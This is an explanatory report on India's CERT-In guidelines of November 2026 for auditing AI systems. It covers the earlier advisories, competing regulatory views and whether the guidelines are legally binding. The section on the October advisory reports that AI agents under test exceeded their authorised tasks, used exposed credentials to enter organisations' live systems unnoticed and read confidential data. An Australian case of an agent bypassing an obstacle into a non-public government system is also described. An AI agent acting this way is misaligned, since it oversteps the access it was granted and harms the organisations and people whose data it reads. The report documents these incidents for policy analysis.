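# CERT-In's November 2026 guidelines on AI security audits in India

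## CERT-In and the events that led to the guidelines

On 4 November 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for computer security incidents, issued guidelines for auditing the security of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They cover companies and government bodies in every sector, as Business Standard reported in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). CERT-In wants organisations to sort their AI systems into four risk classes, audit them, keep records of their activity and report security incidents within six hours.

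India has no general AI law on which such guidelines could build. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, point instead to frameworks and guidelines, including the AI Governance Guidelines that the IT ministry released in November 2025. During 2026 CERT-In published several documents of its own on AI and security: an advisory in April, a long blueprint in May, guidelines for technology suppliers in June, and a second advisory in October. In the October advisory, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents had entered Indian organisations' systems without permission.

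### What CERT-In is and does

CERT-In is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes it as the agency that responds to cyber attacks on Indian networks. It began work in 2004, and a 2008 amendment to the Information Technology Act made it the national agency for incident response. It serves companies, public bodies and individual users, but a separate centre is responsible for the computer systems most critical to national security and essential services.

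When an organisation reports an incident, CERT-In's analysts register it, judge how severe it is and ask for evidence, usually logs (time-stamped records of what a system did and who used it). They advise on containing the damage and restoring service. CERT-In also warns other organisations that face the same threat. If the attack came from abroad, it can contact its counterparts there through networks such as FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams. The police and the courts handle any prosecution of the attacker.

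Much of the agency's work starts before anyone reports an incident. Its staff look for intrusions, run exercises and keep a list of vetted audit firms, the "empanelled" auditors. According to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament in July 2026 that 1,470 people from 345 organisations had taken part in cybersecurity exercises. He also said that CERT-In was using AI to detect malicious internet domains and that a new certification programme was training security professionals in AI. Attendance is weak evidence of how well prepared those organisations are, and the October advisory gives some reason to doubt that Indian organisations in general are ready.

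CERT-In also issues rules and advice. According to the Indian law firm JSA (2026), section 70B of the Information Technology Act allows the agency to issue directions, guidelines, advisories and other papers on preventing, handling and reporting incidents. A direction is an order under the statute, and an organisation that disobeys it risks a penalty. The best-known directions, issued in April 2022, made it compulsory to report many kinds of incident within six hours. A guideline sets out what CERT-In thinks an organisation should do. An advisory is usually shorter and warns of a particular threat. CERT-In does not always distinguish clearly between these kinds of document. In June 2026 it introduced one text as "compliance guidelines / recommendations" and then listed "specific obligations" in it.

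### Terms

For the purposes of the audits, an AI system is software built around a model that has learned from data and produces predictions, text, images or decisions. Examples include a bank's credit-scoring model and a hospital's chatbot.

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions. A chatbot might explain how to search a database, whereas an agent can run the search, read the result and decide on the next step, often without a person approving each move. In an October 2026 advisory on its *Advisories* page, CERT-In defines an agent as software that can plan work on its own, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet over extended periods. The definition covers both a customer-service agent that issues refunds and an agent that searches for passwords.

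A security incident is a real or suspected event that breaches the security of a computer system, such as someone reading or changing data without permission or knocking a service offline. In this report, "AI security incident" covers two kinds of event. In the first, an attacker compromises an AI system, for example by planting instructions in a document that the system will read (prompt injection) or by tampering with the data from which it learns. In the second, which includes the October cases, an AI system compromises other systems or data.

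A security audit is a structured examination of an organisation's systems, records and working practices against a set of criteria. Auditors may read policies, interview staff, inspect settings and attack the systems to test their defences. An audit shows the state of an organisation's security only at the time of the audit, so CERT-In pairs it with continuous monitoring, in which software and staff keep checking systems between audits.

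### Three documents from April to June 2026

The first of the 2026 documents was an advisory of 26 April, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In it, CERT-In added the risk from these models to its official list of threats and asked organisations to guard against it.

A month later, CERT-In issued a much fuller text, the 38-page *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May. Its main argument is that AI could leave defenders less time to fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its settings that an attacker can use. Attackers once needed days or weeks to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, which gave defenders a chance to install the supplier's repair, or patch. If AI shortens the attackers' work, each day that a flaw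 stays open becomes more dangerous, and an organisation that checks its systems once a year will usually check too late. CERT-In concludes that periodic assessments are no longer enough by themselves.

The blueprint's main addition was a set of target times for repairs. The shortest applies to flaws that attackers are already known to exploit and that affect internet-facing systems and an organisation's most valuable systems. CERT-In wants the organisation to contain the danger at once and to "patch, mitigate, or remove exposure within 12 hours where feasible". The target is one day for other critical flaws exposed to the internet, three days for critical flaws in valuable internal systems, and five days for high-severity flaws.

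An organisation can meet the 12-hour timeline without a patch by disconnecting the system or blocking access to the faulty part. CERT-In calls all the times "indicative", and the words "where feasible" allow for cases such as a hospital or power company that cannot simply switch a system off.

One chapter of the blueprint deals with the organisation's own use of AI, and it anticipates a good deal of what followed in November. CERT-In advises organisations to:

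- keep an inventory of their AI systems, including tools that staff use without approval;
- assess the risks before putting a system into use;
- restrict the sensitive information that staff may upload to public AI services;
- control who can reach the AI systems.

The blueprint also recommends logging AI activity, testing AI systems against manipulation, and continuous audits by empanelled firms in line with CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025. It repeats the six-hour reporting time. All this is advice, which CERT-In "encouraged" organisations to follow according to their own risks. However, Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026), of the law firm Khaitan & Co, read the blueprint as treating continuous assessment as a basic expectation, and thought the threat of an AI-enabled incident might push the government to regulate in the near term.

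CERT-In's third document, *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), dated 10 June, covered software vendors, hardware makers, cloud companies and other technology providers operating in India. Indian cybersecurity rules had until then mainly covered organisations that suffer incidents, according to MZM Legal, a law firm whose article appears in Mondaq's *India* collection. CERT-In addressed suppliers because those organisations can't install a patch until someone has written it. Under the guidelines, suppliers should tell customers and CERT-In about serious flaws immediately, provide lists of the components in their products, and test those products with both AI tools and older methods.

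CERT-In also suggested how fast suppliers should produce patches or temporary protections, with shorter times for flaws that attackers could probably exploit with AI. Severity is scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Hasty changes to operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes (such as factory controllers), can stop production or endanger people.

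| Severity of the flaw | Ordinary IT, AI exploitation likely | Ordinary IT, other reported flaws | Operational technology, AI exploitation likely | Operational technology, other reported flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | Emergency release | 5 days | 7–15 days | 15–30 days |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 7 days | 15 days | 15–30 days | 30–60 days |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 14 days | 30 days | 30–60 days | 60–90 days |

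In most rows, the time is roughly halved for flaws that AI might exploit. Sorting flaws this way may be hard in practice, because as models improve, fewer flaws will be ones that AI probably cannot exploit, and the shorter times could become the norm.

CERT-In also wrote in the June text that it and other Indian organisations may test suppliers' products independently or hire outside auditors to do so. It told suppliers to assess the risk of AI-enabled services by the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, its connections to other systems and its possible impact. The November guidelines include three of these four, in slightly different words, among the factors that decide a system's risk class.

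### The October advisory

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In published advisory CIAD-2026-0049, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", and rated it critical. CERT-In reported two categories of incident in which "the attacker was an AI agent". In one, agents that AI companies were testing had strayed into the systems of Indian organisations. In the other, criminals had deliberately used AI agents to carry out attacks.

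Several AI model providers voluntarily told CERT-In that their models, acting as agents, had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents had gone beyond the tasks their developers authorised and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

They got in using passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configurations or public code repositories. They also got in through overly broad permissions in cloud services. In these cases, agents also worked out and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, which suggests that the weakness had not been fixed in between.

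CERT-In did not describe the tasks the agents were working on. A better-documented case from Australia shows how an ordinary task can lead to unauthorised access. According to Deshmukh (2026) in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, a Japanese summary of an analysis in The Hindu, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending in one part of the country when it met an obstacle, took steps that nobody had authorised and reached a non-public area of a government system. No one had told it to attack anything. It is not known whether the Indian cases began with equally innocent tasks or with tests of hacking ability.

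Similar incidents had already been reported elsewhere. According to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI said in July that its models had breached a start-up during testing, and Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases in 2026 of its models hacking external systems. The Indian disclosure was the country's first official account of such an incident. In *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Goswamy (2026) likewise calls the attack India's first disclosed cyber incident in which an AI agent took the place of a human attacker.

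None of the organisations in the disclosed cases noticed the access. Deccan Chronicle reported in *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) that every incident came to light only because the AI provider disclosed it after an internal review. Without those reviews and disclosures, CERT-In might never have heard of these cases.

The finding shows that agents can read confidential records in several Indian organisations unnoticed, but it is hard to judge what share of organisations would miss them. CERT-In did not say how many incidents or organisations were involved, and it learned of all the cases in this group through the AI companies. An organisation that spotted a stray agent early and blocked it may never have appeared in a provider's disclosure.

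CERT-In found the second category through its own forensic work and its searches for intruders. In a campaign against Indian entities, financially motivated attackers used publicly available hacking tools built around AI. These tools could run several agents in parallel for hours or days. CERT-In saw large numbers of the tools running on infrastructure in several countries, and others keep rebranding and misusing them.

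In this campaign, the time from first entry to final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims that had not fully cleaned up suffered another, larger attack within days. CERT-In published no figures to support the comparison, which is based on a single campaign and so cannot be treated as an average for attacks in India. Even so, a defence that relies on someone reading an alert the next morning would be too slow against an attack like this.

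For all the novelty of the attackers, the weaknesses they used were old. CERT-In calls them "conventional" across all the agent-driven incidents it had recently observed. Deshmukh lists the main ones:

- access keys left in program code;
- retired or test interfaces still open to the outside;
- payment keys stored without encryption;
- cloud accounts with more permissions than they need;
- administrators' login pages on the internet that ask for no second proof of identity.

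Security staff knew about all these kinds of faults long before AI agents existed, and an ordinary IT audit should look for every one of them. But agents can now find and exploit them faster than human attackers can, and in many more places at once.

CERT-In did not name the AI providers or the victims. Deshmukh notes that it also gave no dates or sectors and did not say whether anyone had told the affected organisations. According to her summary, The Hindu's analysis found no public statement by a leading AI company that mentioned the Indian break-ins, and called on CERT-In to name those responsible. There are reasons for discretion, since a company that expects public blame may disclose less next time, and criminals could use the name of a victim whose systems are still weak. But without these details, nobody outside CERT-In and the providers can check how serious the incidents were, and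 people whose data an AI agent read may not know about it.

In the advisory, CERT-In also told AI developers to run research and evaluation in environments that block outgoing network connections by default. This measure addresses the first category of incident at its source, but it does not stop criminals who run their own tools. An audit of an Indian victim could not put it in place.

### The November guidelines in outline

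CERT-In issued the audit guidelines 20 days after the advisory, but the timing does not show that the incidents prompted them. The May blueprint had already called for continuous audits, monitoring and better control of AI systems, so the agency was moving in this direction before it disclosed any break-in by an agent. The advisory and the guidelines also deal with partly different problems. In the disclosed cases, the AI belonged to a foreign or domestic developer whom CERT-In did not name, and the agents could have got in whether or not the victim used any AI itself. The guidelines mainly concern the AI systems that an organisation runs, so even a careful audit of all those systems could miss a password left in public code unless the auditors looked beyond the AI.

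Press reports describe the guidelines' main requirements. According to Business Standard, government and private organisations must report all AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours. They must class every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on how severe an incident could be, how much the system decides by itself, how sensitive, extensive and exposed the data are, and whether the organisation could reverse the harm or recover the data. The depth, frequency and independence of the audit depend on the class, as do the documentation and human oversight that CERT-In expects. Audits should cover nine domains whatever the class, including governance, data quality and privacy, model risk management, bias and fairness, and explainability (how far people can understand why a system produced a given result). Organisations must keep logs for 180 days, synchronise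 the clocks of all AI components, be able to trace training data, settings, prompts and system changes, and monitor their systems continuously. Small firms and startups get no exemption or lighter standard for high-risk and critical systems, as Hindustan Times reported in *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The newspaper adds that CERT-In named no legal provision for the guidelines, no starting date and no consequence for organisations that do not follow them.

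## Three views on how India should secure AI systems

Indian officials, companies and researchers broadly agree that AI systems need better protection, but they disagree over how much the state should demand, and from whom. CERT-In favours firm requirements for every sector. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 favour existing law, voluntary measures and duties that increase with risk, and some in the technology industry hold a similar view. Other officials and researchers want new legislation, a regulator with real powers, or a public record of what goes wrong.

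The IT ministry is involved in all three positions. CERT-In is part of the ministry, the ministry released the 2025 guidelines, and both its minister and its top civil servant have said that India may need an AI law. The three views therefore overlap, and several people quoted below hold parts of more than one. Apart from CERT-In's own explanation of the November 2026 guidelines, every statement quoted here predates them, so none was a response to them.

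### Firm and uniform requirements

When CERT-In released the November guidelines, its main argument was that AI governance "cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity controls", as Business Standard reported. It wants organisations to show that someone is accountable for their AI systems, that they test the systems and control the data and models, and that people oversee them. It also wants monitoring, outside checks and a plan for incidents.

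The objection to relying on ethical principles is that a lender can promise its AI will be fair and secure without anyone testing the model, and its customers cannot tell from the promise whether it is true. An auditor can ask for test results, logs and records of the training data. That is why the traceability CERT-In asks for includes independent verification.

Ordinary security controls can miss prompt injection attacks. A firewall blocks forbidden connections, and a virus scanner looks for malicious code, but the harmful instruction may be in an ordinary email that the AI system is allowed to read, where neither tool would catch it. Ajay Tyagi and Basu Chandola describe this kind of risk in *The new rules of cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Standard column published a week before the guidelines. They add that AI agents can reach outside tools, databases and operational systems, and that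 weak control over this access can cause damage far beyond the AI application.

A second argument comes from the incidents that CERT-In disclosed in October 2026, in which AI agents had entered organisations without their knowledge. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis explained in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) that an agent using a stolen password or an overly broad permission can reach information "without any security alarms" because it looks like an authorised user. Sunil Sharma of Sophos, also a security company, advised organisations to treat each agent as a separate identity with as little access as possible, keep logs, monitor continuously and rehearse a break-in at 2 a.m.

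Both companies sell security products, so they gain when customers buy more monitoring. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, a third supplier, at least gave buyers a way to test these products. He said they should ask for concrete evidence that a defence system can detect the misuse of a valid password and track the intruder between systems in real time. A product that cannot do this would also have missed the October intrusions.

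CERT-In and the government also cite speed in support of their view. In its June 2026 guidelines for technology suppliers, CERT-In wrote that recent incidents, including misuse of AI models and automated attacks, had "fundamentally altered the cyber threat landscape". Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, made a similar case to parliament in July, ANI reported in *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). He said AI can search for targets, exploit flaws and write convincing fraudulent messages in many languages, which makes attacks cheaper and harder to detect.

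Tyagi and Chandola conclude, as CERT-In did in its May blueprint, that security built mainly on periodic audits may become insufficient. Fast reporting also matters to organisations that have not yet been attacked, because when CERT-In learns of a threat from a victim's report, a late report delays its warning to everyone else.

CERT-In classifies AI systems rather than the companies that own them, so its requirements don't vary with company size. A credit-scoring model at a startup with 20 staff may hold as many sensitive records as one at a large bank, and a leak would harm a borrower just as much in either case. On this reasoning, size should make no difference once a system counts as high-risk or critical. The requirements do vary with risk, and low-risk systems face lighter audits.

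The October incidents are good evidence for one part of this case, that organisations fail to notice intruders. But ordinary controls, properly applied, would have kept the agents out, so the incidents are stronger evidence for enforcing basic security than for auditing AI systems separately. The need for separate audits rests on attacks against AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection.

### Light and graded rules

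MeitY, the IT ministry, set up a committee in July 2025 to draft a framework for AI governance and asked it to draw on existing laws, developments abroad, published research and public comments. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 2026), a summary by the government's press office, PIB, lists the framework's seven principles, called sutras: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable design, and safety with resilience and sustainability.

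This approach differs most clearly from CERT-In's in its principle of "Innovation over restraint". The committee wrote that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". It argued that AI can speed up growth and help the country compete, so rules should encourage people to adopt it. But the condition "all other things being equal" limits the principle a good deal. Other things are not equal when a system could endanger patients or cut off electricity, so a strict rule for that system would not contradict the committee.

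The committee reviewed Indian law on information technology, data protection, consumer protection, crime and several other fields, and concluded that current laws can deal with many AI risks. For example, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to a company whether it handles personal data with a chatbot or a spreadsheet. The committee therefore recommended explaining how current laws apply to AI before writing new ones, and then filling specific gaps, such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

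The committee put these steps in order:

- In the short term, the government would set up coordinating bodies, study the gaps in the law, develop an Indian method of classifying AI risks and encourage voluntary measures.
- In the medium term, it would publish common standards, including for cybersecurity, start a national database of AI incidents, amend laws where necessary and let companies try out new systems under supervision in high-risk fields.
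- In the long term, it would adopt new laws to deal with emerging risks.

Obligations would depend on what each party does, how much risk it creates and how carefully it has acted. A company that only distributes another firm's chatbot would have lighter obligations than one that builds a diagnostic tool for hospitals. The committee did recommend some compulsory measures: human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors, where people might lose control of an AI system, and channels for complaints.

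The committee also conceded the main objection to its own approach, which is that voluntary frameworks cannot be enforced and companies "need meaningful pressure to comply", according to PIB. It hoped to supply some of that pressure through audits, transparency reports and self-certification, in which a company declares that it meets a standard. Self-certification costs little, but it would not have helped organisations that believed their systems were secure while AI agents were already reading their files.

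Much of the practical work would fall to sector regulators, and Tyagi and Chandola offer examples from finance. The Reserve Bank of India makes company boards responsible for technology risks. In 2024 the securities regulator SEBI introduced an index that scores firms on 23 weighted measures of cybersecurity. SEBI also provides for shared monitoring centres to support smaller institutions. On 30 October 2026 the telecom regulator TRAI released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026).

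Sector regulators know what can go wrong in their own industries, which gives them an advantage over a single scheme for banks, hospitals and farms. Their rules can still be demanding. Tyagi and Chandola want them to require security assessments of AI systems in critical sectors before use and after major updates. They share CERT-In's worry about fast attacks, but would "adapt these arrangements rather than build a parallel regulatory system". However, many companies that use AI have no specialised regulator, so relying on sector regulators would leave gaps in coverage.

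The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which the technology industry association Nasscom set up, published a guide to liability for AI agents on 30 October 2026, five days before CERT-In's guidelines came out. According to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), DSCI explains how existing legal doctrines apply when an agent causes harm and several companies played a part, and it proposes no new standards. Those involved may include the organisation that used the agent, the firm that installed it, the makers of the product and its tools, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model.

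DSCI calls a simple choice between blaming the user and blaming a supplier "legally flawed". Liability depends largely on who hosts and controls the system. If a hospital rents an agent that runs on a software company's servers, the hospital and the company may share liability. If the hospital runs the model itself and decides what the agent may do, it would probably be mainly responsible for the agent's behaviour. DSCI adds that AI also enters companies through browsers and features in ordinary business software, so a company may be accountable for AI it didn't know it had and had no chance to control.

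Liability can achieve some of what an audit rule does, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to test its systems beforehand. But this works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to its source, and the victims in October had done neither. DSCI's guide is a discussion paper, open to comments from industry and due for periodic updates, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). Vinayak Godse, DSCI's chief executive, argued that any framework must be able to adapt because AI will bring risks that nobody can yet foresee.

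A more immediate worry for startups is that a blanket AI law could burden them and the Indian technology offices of multinationals. Both mostly build on foreign models and cannot change how those models were trained. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, said in September 2026 that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer" (Business Standard, *AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026).

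Mangalwedhe would make rules binding for those who use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, but keep them voluntary for those who make models. He would reconsider the exemption for model makers if an Indian laboratory began training models as large as the leading foreign ones. His position is close to CERT-In's, at least on credit, since CERT-In's high-risk and critical tiers would probably cover many of the same systems.

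Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September, two months before the guidelines, that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to restrict what their AI could do by itself. This strengthens the case for voluntary measures, but the main concern is the companies that did nothing, because attackers will look for them.

### A statute and public accountability

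The government began to speak openly about an AI law in mid-2026. On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary and top civil servant, said that new rules under existing laws had been enough for India's initial concerns about AI and cybersecurity, but that "we may need to make a new law" because the threats were changing. He gave no timetable and said the conversation had just begun, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

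His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. On 23 October he said the risks of AI now warranted a law and the consultation would open in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Only months earlier, the government had said it did not need a law covering all sectors at that stage.

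The change is significant, but it is not yet a commitment to regulate the security of AI systems. On 8 October, Vaishnaw focused on deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video), and a law aimed mainly at those might do little about a hospital's insecure chatbot. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for "a techno-legal solution" combining rules with technical safeguards. He added that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). This last point is similar to the position in the 2025 guidelines.

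Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, argued more strongly for legal powers in September. He told Business Standard that India needs "an independent regulator with actual teeth" for high-risk AI and the most capable models. He said the regulator should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay the release of an unsafe system. Industry bodies can agree on common tests, he argued, but without such powers they can only coordinate their members. He said lower-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards.

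Padmanabhuni's company would probably gain from compulsory testing, but the argument for it does not depend on that. A supplier that finds a serious flaw just before a launch has a commercial reason to go ahead anyway, and a voluntary code gives nobody the authority to stop it. He also wants tests to reflect Indian conditions, including regional accents, caste, religion and gender. A foreign model may pass its maker's tests and still work badly for many people in India.

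*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, has the most detailed plan for public accountability. It was published in October 2025, a year before CERT-In's guidelines. Raju and Ravindran note that India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents, and propose an independent ombudsman to fill the gap. The ombudsman would run a national database linked to regional and sectoral ones. A health regulator, for example, could keep its own records, and the ombudsman could search all the linked databases.

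Developers and operators of high-risk public AI systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily work. Citizens could also report problems. Software would collect Indian cases from news articles, court documents and existing international databases, which would help find incidents that companies prefer not to disclose.

Each incident would then be assessed, published and reported to those concerned, and the response would be tracked until the matter was resolved. Raju and Ravindran want clear time limits for reporting, verifying and publishing incidents. They would protect sensitive information by removing identifying details and giving different users different levels of access. Sector regulators would help analyse incidents and could impose fines or take a system out of service. People harmed by AI could complain to the organisation first and then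 to a national body. A separate public register, "Public Sector AI Watch", would list the AI systems that government bodies use for public services.

The IIT Madras definition of an AI incident is much wider than CERT-In's remit. It covers cyber incidents, but also injury, discrimination, damage to property and violations of constitutional rights. Suppose a welfare office's AI wrongly removes thousands of families from a food programme. This may not count as a security incident, because nobody has broken into anything, but it would clearly belong in the IIT Madras database. CERT-In's November guidelines ask auditors to look at bias and fairness, but an audit gives the affected families no way to complain.

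The other big difference is publication. When an organisation reports to CERT-In, the agency can help it and warn others, but the public may learn very little. In October, CERT-In named neither the victims nor the AI companies involved. With a public record, researchers could see which kinds of system fail most often, and buyers could avoid products with a bad history. Attackers could also read it, which is a good reason to delay publishing technical details until the victim has repaired the flaw.

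The proposal might not have revealed the October intrusions. Automatic news searches would not have found them before CERT-In disclosed them, and the victims could not report what they had not noticed. CERT-In learned of the intrusions because AI companies volunteered the information. Raju and Ravindran want legislation to require AI providers to disclose risks and incidents. But this duty would apply to AI components deployed in India, so it might not cover an agent being tested in another country.

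A statute would also be harder to enforce against companies that operate from abroad. In the same July remarks, Krishnan said that many providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and encrypt the connection, do not register in India and offer their services from other countries. He wanted both technical and legal solutions to that. The example shows that a legal duty still has to be enforced, though this would be easier with foreign AI developers that have staff and large customers in India than with a small VPN provider.

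### What the three views share

Although the three views differ, nearly everyone quoted here would place heavier demands on AI systems that can do more harm. CERT-In uses four tiers, the 2025 committee wanted an Indian method of classifying risks, and Raju and Ravindran ask for classes suited to each field. Even Mangalwedhe, who warns against a blanket law, wants binding rules for AI that decides who gets a loan or a job.

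All three approaches also depend on learning from incidents. CERT-In wants incident reports so that it can respond, while the 2025 committee and the IIT Madras paper both proposed a national database. All three give human oversight an important role, at least where mistakes would be serious. Independent testing also has wide support, and Mangalwedhe considers it more urgent for India than another set of principles.

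Because of this common ground, a future government could combine the approaches. For example, it could keep CERT-In's audits for the most dangerous systems, leave the rest to sector regulators and voluntary standards, and pass a short law to create the incident database. Whether that would work depends on five questions on which the three views differ.

### Five points of disagreement

The most basic difference between the three views is over legal force. CERT-In tells organisations what they "must" do, the 2025 committee would begin with existing law and voluntary measures, and supporters of a statute think new powers are needed. If the Information Technology Act already allows CERT-In to enforce its guidelines, a new law would add less than its supporters expect. Otherwise, CERT-In's requirements may be as voluntary in practice as the measures the committee recommended.

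There is general agreement on classifying AI systems, but deciding how to do it is harder. CERT-In applies one set of four tiers to every sector. The 2025 committee wanted sectors to contribute to the design, and Raju and Ravindran warn that a single approach for the whole country could deepen existing inequalities. They would base the classes on evidence about real incidents. A common scheme is simpler, but it makes systems easier to compare only if a bank and a hospital that face similar risks arrive at the same tier.

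CERT-In gives organisations six hours to report an AI incident after noticing it. Industry groups objected to the same limit when the agency introduced it for other cyber incidents in 2022. The IIT Madras authors also favour fixed deadlines, but they want a checked and published account at the end, which takes longer to produce than a warning. The dispute is partly about what a report is for and partly about how much an organisation can know within six hours.

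The three views also differ on the role of audits and monitoring. CERT-In relies on both and uses outside auditors for independence. The 2025 committee treated audits as one tool among several, alongside companies' own declarations. Padmanabhuni wants a regulator that can order tests and act on the results. Tyagi and Chandola point to a case that should worry all three. In October 2026, a researcher found weak encryption keys at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Independent auditors had examined the company without finding them.

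Finally, CERT-In makes no allowance for small companies that run high-risk or critical systems, whereas Mangalwedhe fears that broad rules would burden startups most. SEBI's shared monitoring centres offer a possible compromise, in which small firms meet the same standard but get help with the cost.

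## Whether organisations are legally bound to follow the guidelines

The November guidelines cite no law and set no starting date or penalty, as Hindustan Times reported, but press accounts often describe them as if they were mandatory. Business Standard used "must" for most of the requirements, but only "should" for conducting audits. This wording is mostly the reporter's, and "must" creates a legal duty only if a law makes the requirement binding.

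No law seems to require most companies to undergo the new AI audits. But a few of the requirements repeat duties that CERT-In had already imposed by order, and a regulator, a contract or a court can make some of the others binding.

### What section 70B allows

Section 70B(4)(e) of the Information Technology Act 2000 lists issuing guidelines among CERT-In's functions, so CERT-In needs no further permission to publish guidelines on AI security. But the same paragraph covers white papers, which companies are not legally bound to follow, so issuing a document under it does not by itself make the document binding.

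To carry out its functions, CERT-In has the power under sub-section (6) to demand information from, and give directions to, service providers, intermediaries (businesses that carry or host other people's data), data centres, companies and "any other person". It can use this power against a single company, for example by demanding the logs of a hacked server, or against everyone at once.

Sub-section (7) makes it an offence to withhold the information or disobey the direction, with a maximum penalty of one year in prison, a fine, or both. The Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 removed or reduced criminal penalties in many Indian laws, but it kept this prison term and raised the maximum fine from one lakh (100,000) rupees to one crore (10 million). If a company commits the offence, the people in charge of its business can also be guilty under section 85, unless they prove that they did not know of the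 offence or took proper care to prevent it.

Under sub-section (8), a court may take up the offence only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files a complaint, so a customer whose data leaked cannot start a prosecution.

Sub-section (7) refers to information and directions under sub-section (6), but not to guidelines under sub-section (4), and the Act has no separate offence of ignoring guidelines. Whether a CERT-In document is legally binding therefore depends largely on which power CERT-In used to issue it.

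### An order, a hybrid and a piece of advice

CERT-In made clear that the 2022 Directions are binding. It issued them expressly under sub-section (6), gave organisations 60 days to prepare and warned of punishment under sub-section (7) for non-compliance.

The legal status of the July 2025 audit guidelines is less clear. CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) includes a two-page statement of legal authority that goes through section 70B almost line by line, including the power to give directions and the punishment for disobeying them. The statement also cites rules from 2013 that list security assurance and audit among the agency's activities. CERT-In then says the guidelines are "binding" on the auditors it has vetted and on the audited organisations "covered under the relevant provisions", but does not specify which provisions. On the next page, it calls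 the same guidelines a "reference" for both groups.

CERT-In issued the guidelines under its statutory authority, in line with its powers under section 70B, as the Indian law firm AZB & Partners (2025) wrote. This does not settle whether an audited company commits an offence by ignoring them. CERT-In described its power to give directions but did not clearly use it. The final sentence refers to the agency's statutory authority in general, and CERT-In calls the document guidelines throughout.

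The auditors' position is clearer, because they agree to CERT-In's conditions when they join its list. The 2025 text has a section on the consequences of breaking the guidelines and those conditions. An audit firm removed from the list would lose every client whose regulator requires an empanelled auditor. CERT-In could use the threat of removal to make auditors follow the November guidelines, without issuing any new order to the companies they audit.

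CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint gave only advice (CERT-In, 2026), and Khaitan & Co, in an article on Mondaq, called it "not backed by a statutory rule-making provision". JSA introduced the blueprint by mentioning CERT-In's powers to issue guidelines and to give directions, but still treated its contents as recommendations. The two readings are compatible, because CERT-In's statutory authority to publish the blueprint does not make every target in it an obligation.

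If Hindustan Times is right, the November guidelines contain even fewer legal provisions than the 2025 ones. The menu on CERT-In's advisories page lists the document as "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines", near the blueprint and guidelines for smart cities and satellites, and has a separate entry for "Directions by CERT-In under Section 70B". This doesn't settle the legal question, but it suggests that CERT-In distinguishes the guidelines from its directions.

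Some of the November requirements bind anyway, because they overlap with the 2022 Directions:

| November requirement, as the press reports it | General order from CERT-In behind it |
|---|---|
| Report AI security incidents within six hours | 2022 Directions, for the kinds of incident they list, which include attacks on AI systems |
| Keep logs for 180 days | 2022 Directions |
| Synchronise system clocks | 2022 Directions |
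| Put each AI system in a risk tier | None |
| Audit AI systems across nine domains | None |
| Make training data, settings and prompts traceable | None |
| Monitor AI systems continuously | None |

An AI system can fail in ways that the 2022 list does not clearly cover, and in those cases there is no obvious order that makes the six-hour limit in the November guidelines binding.

### The court challenge to the 2022 Directions

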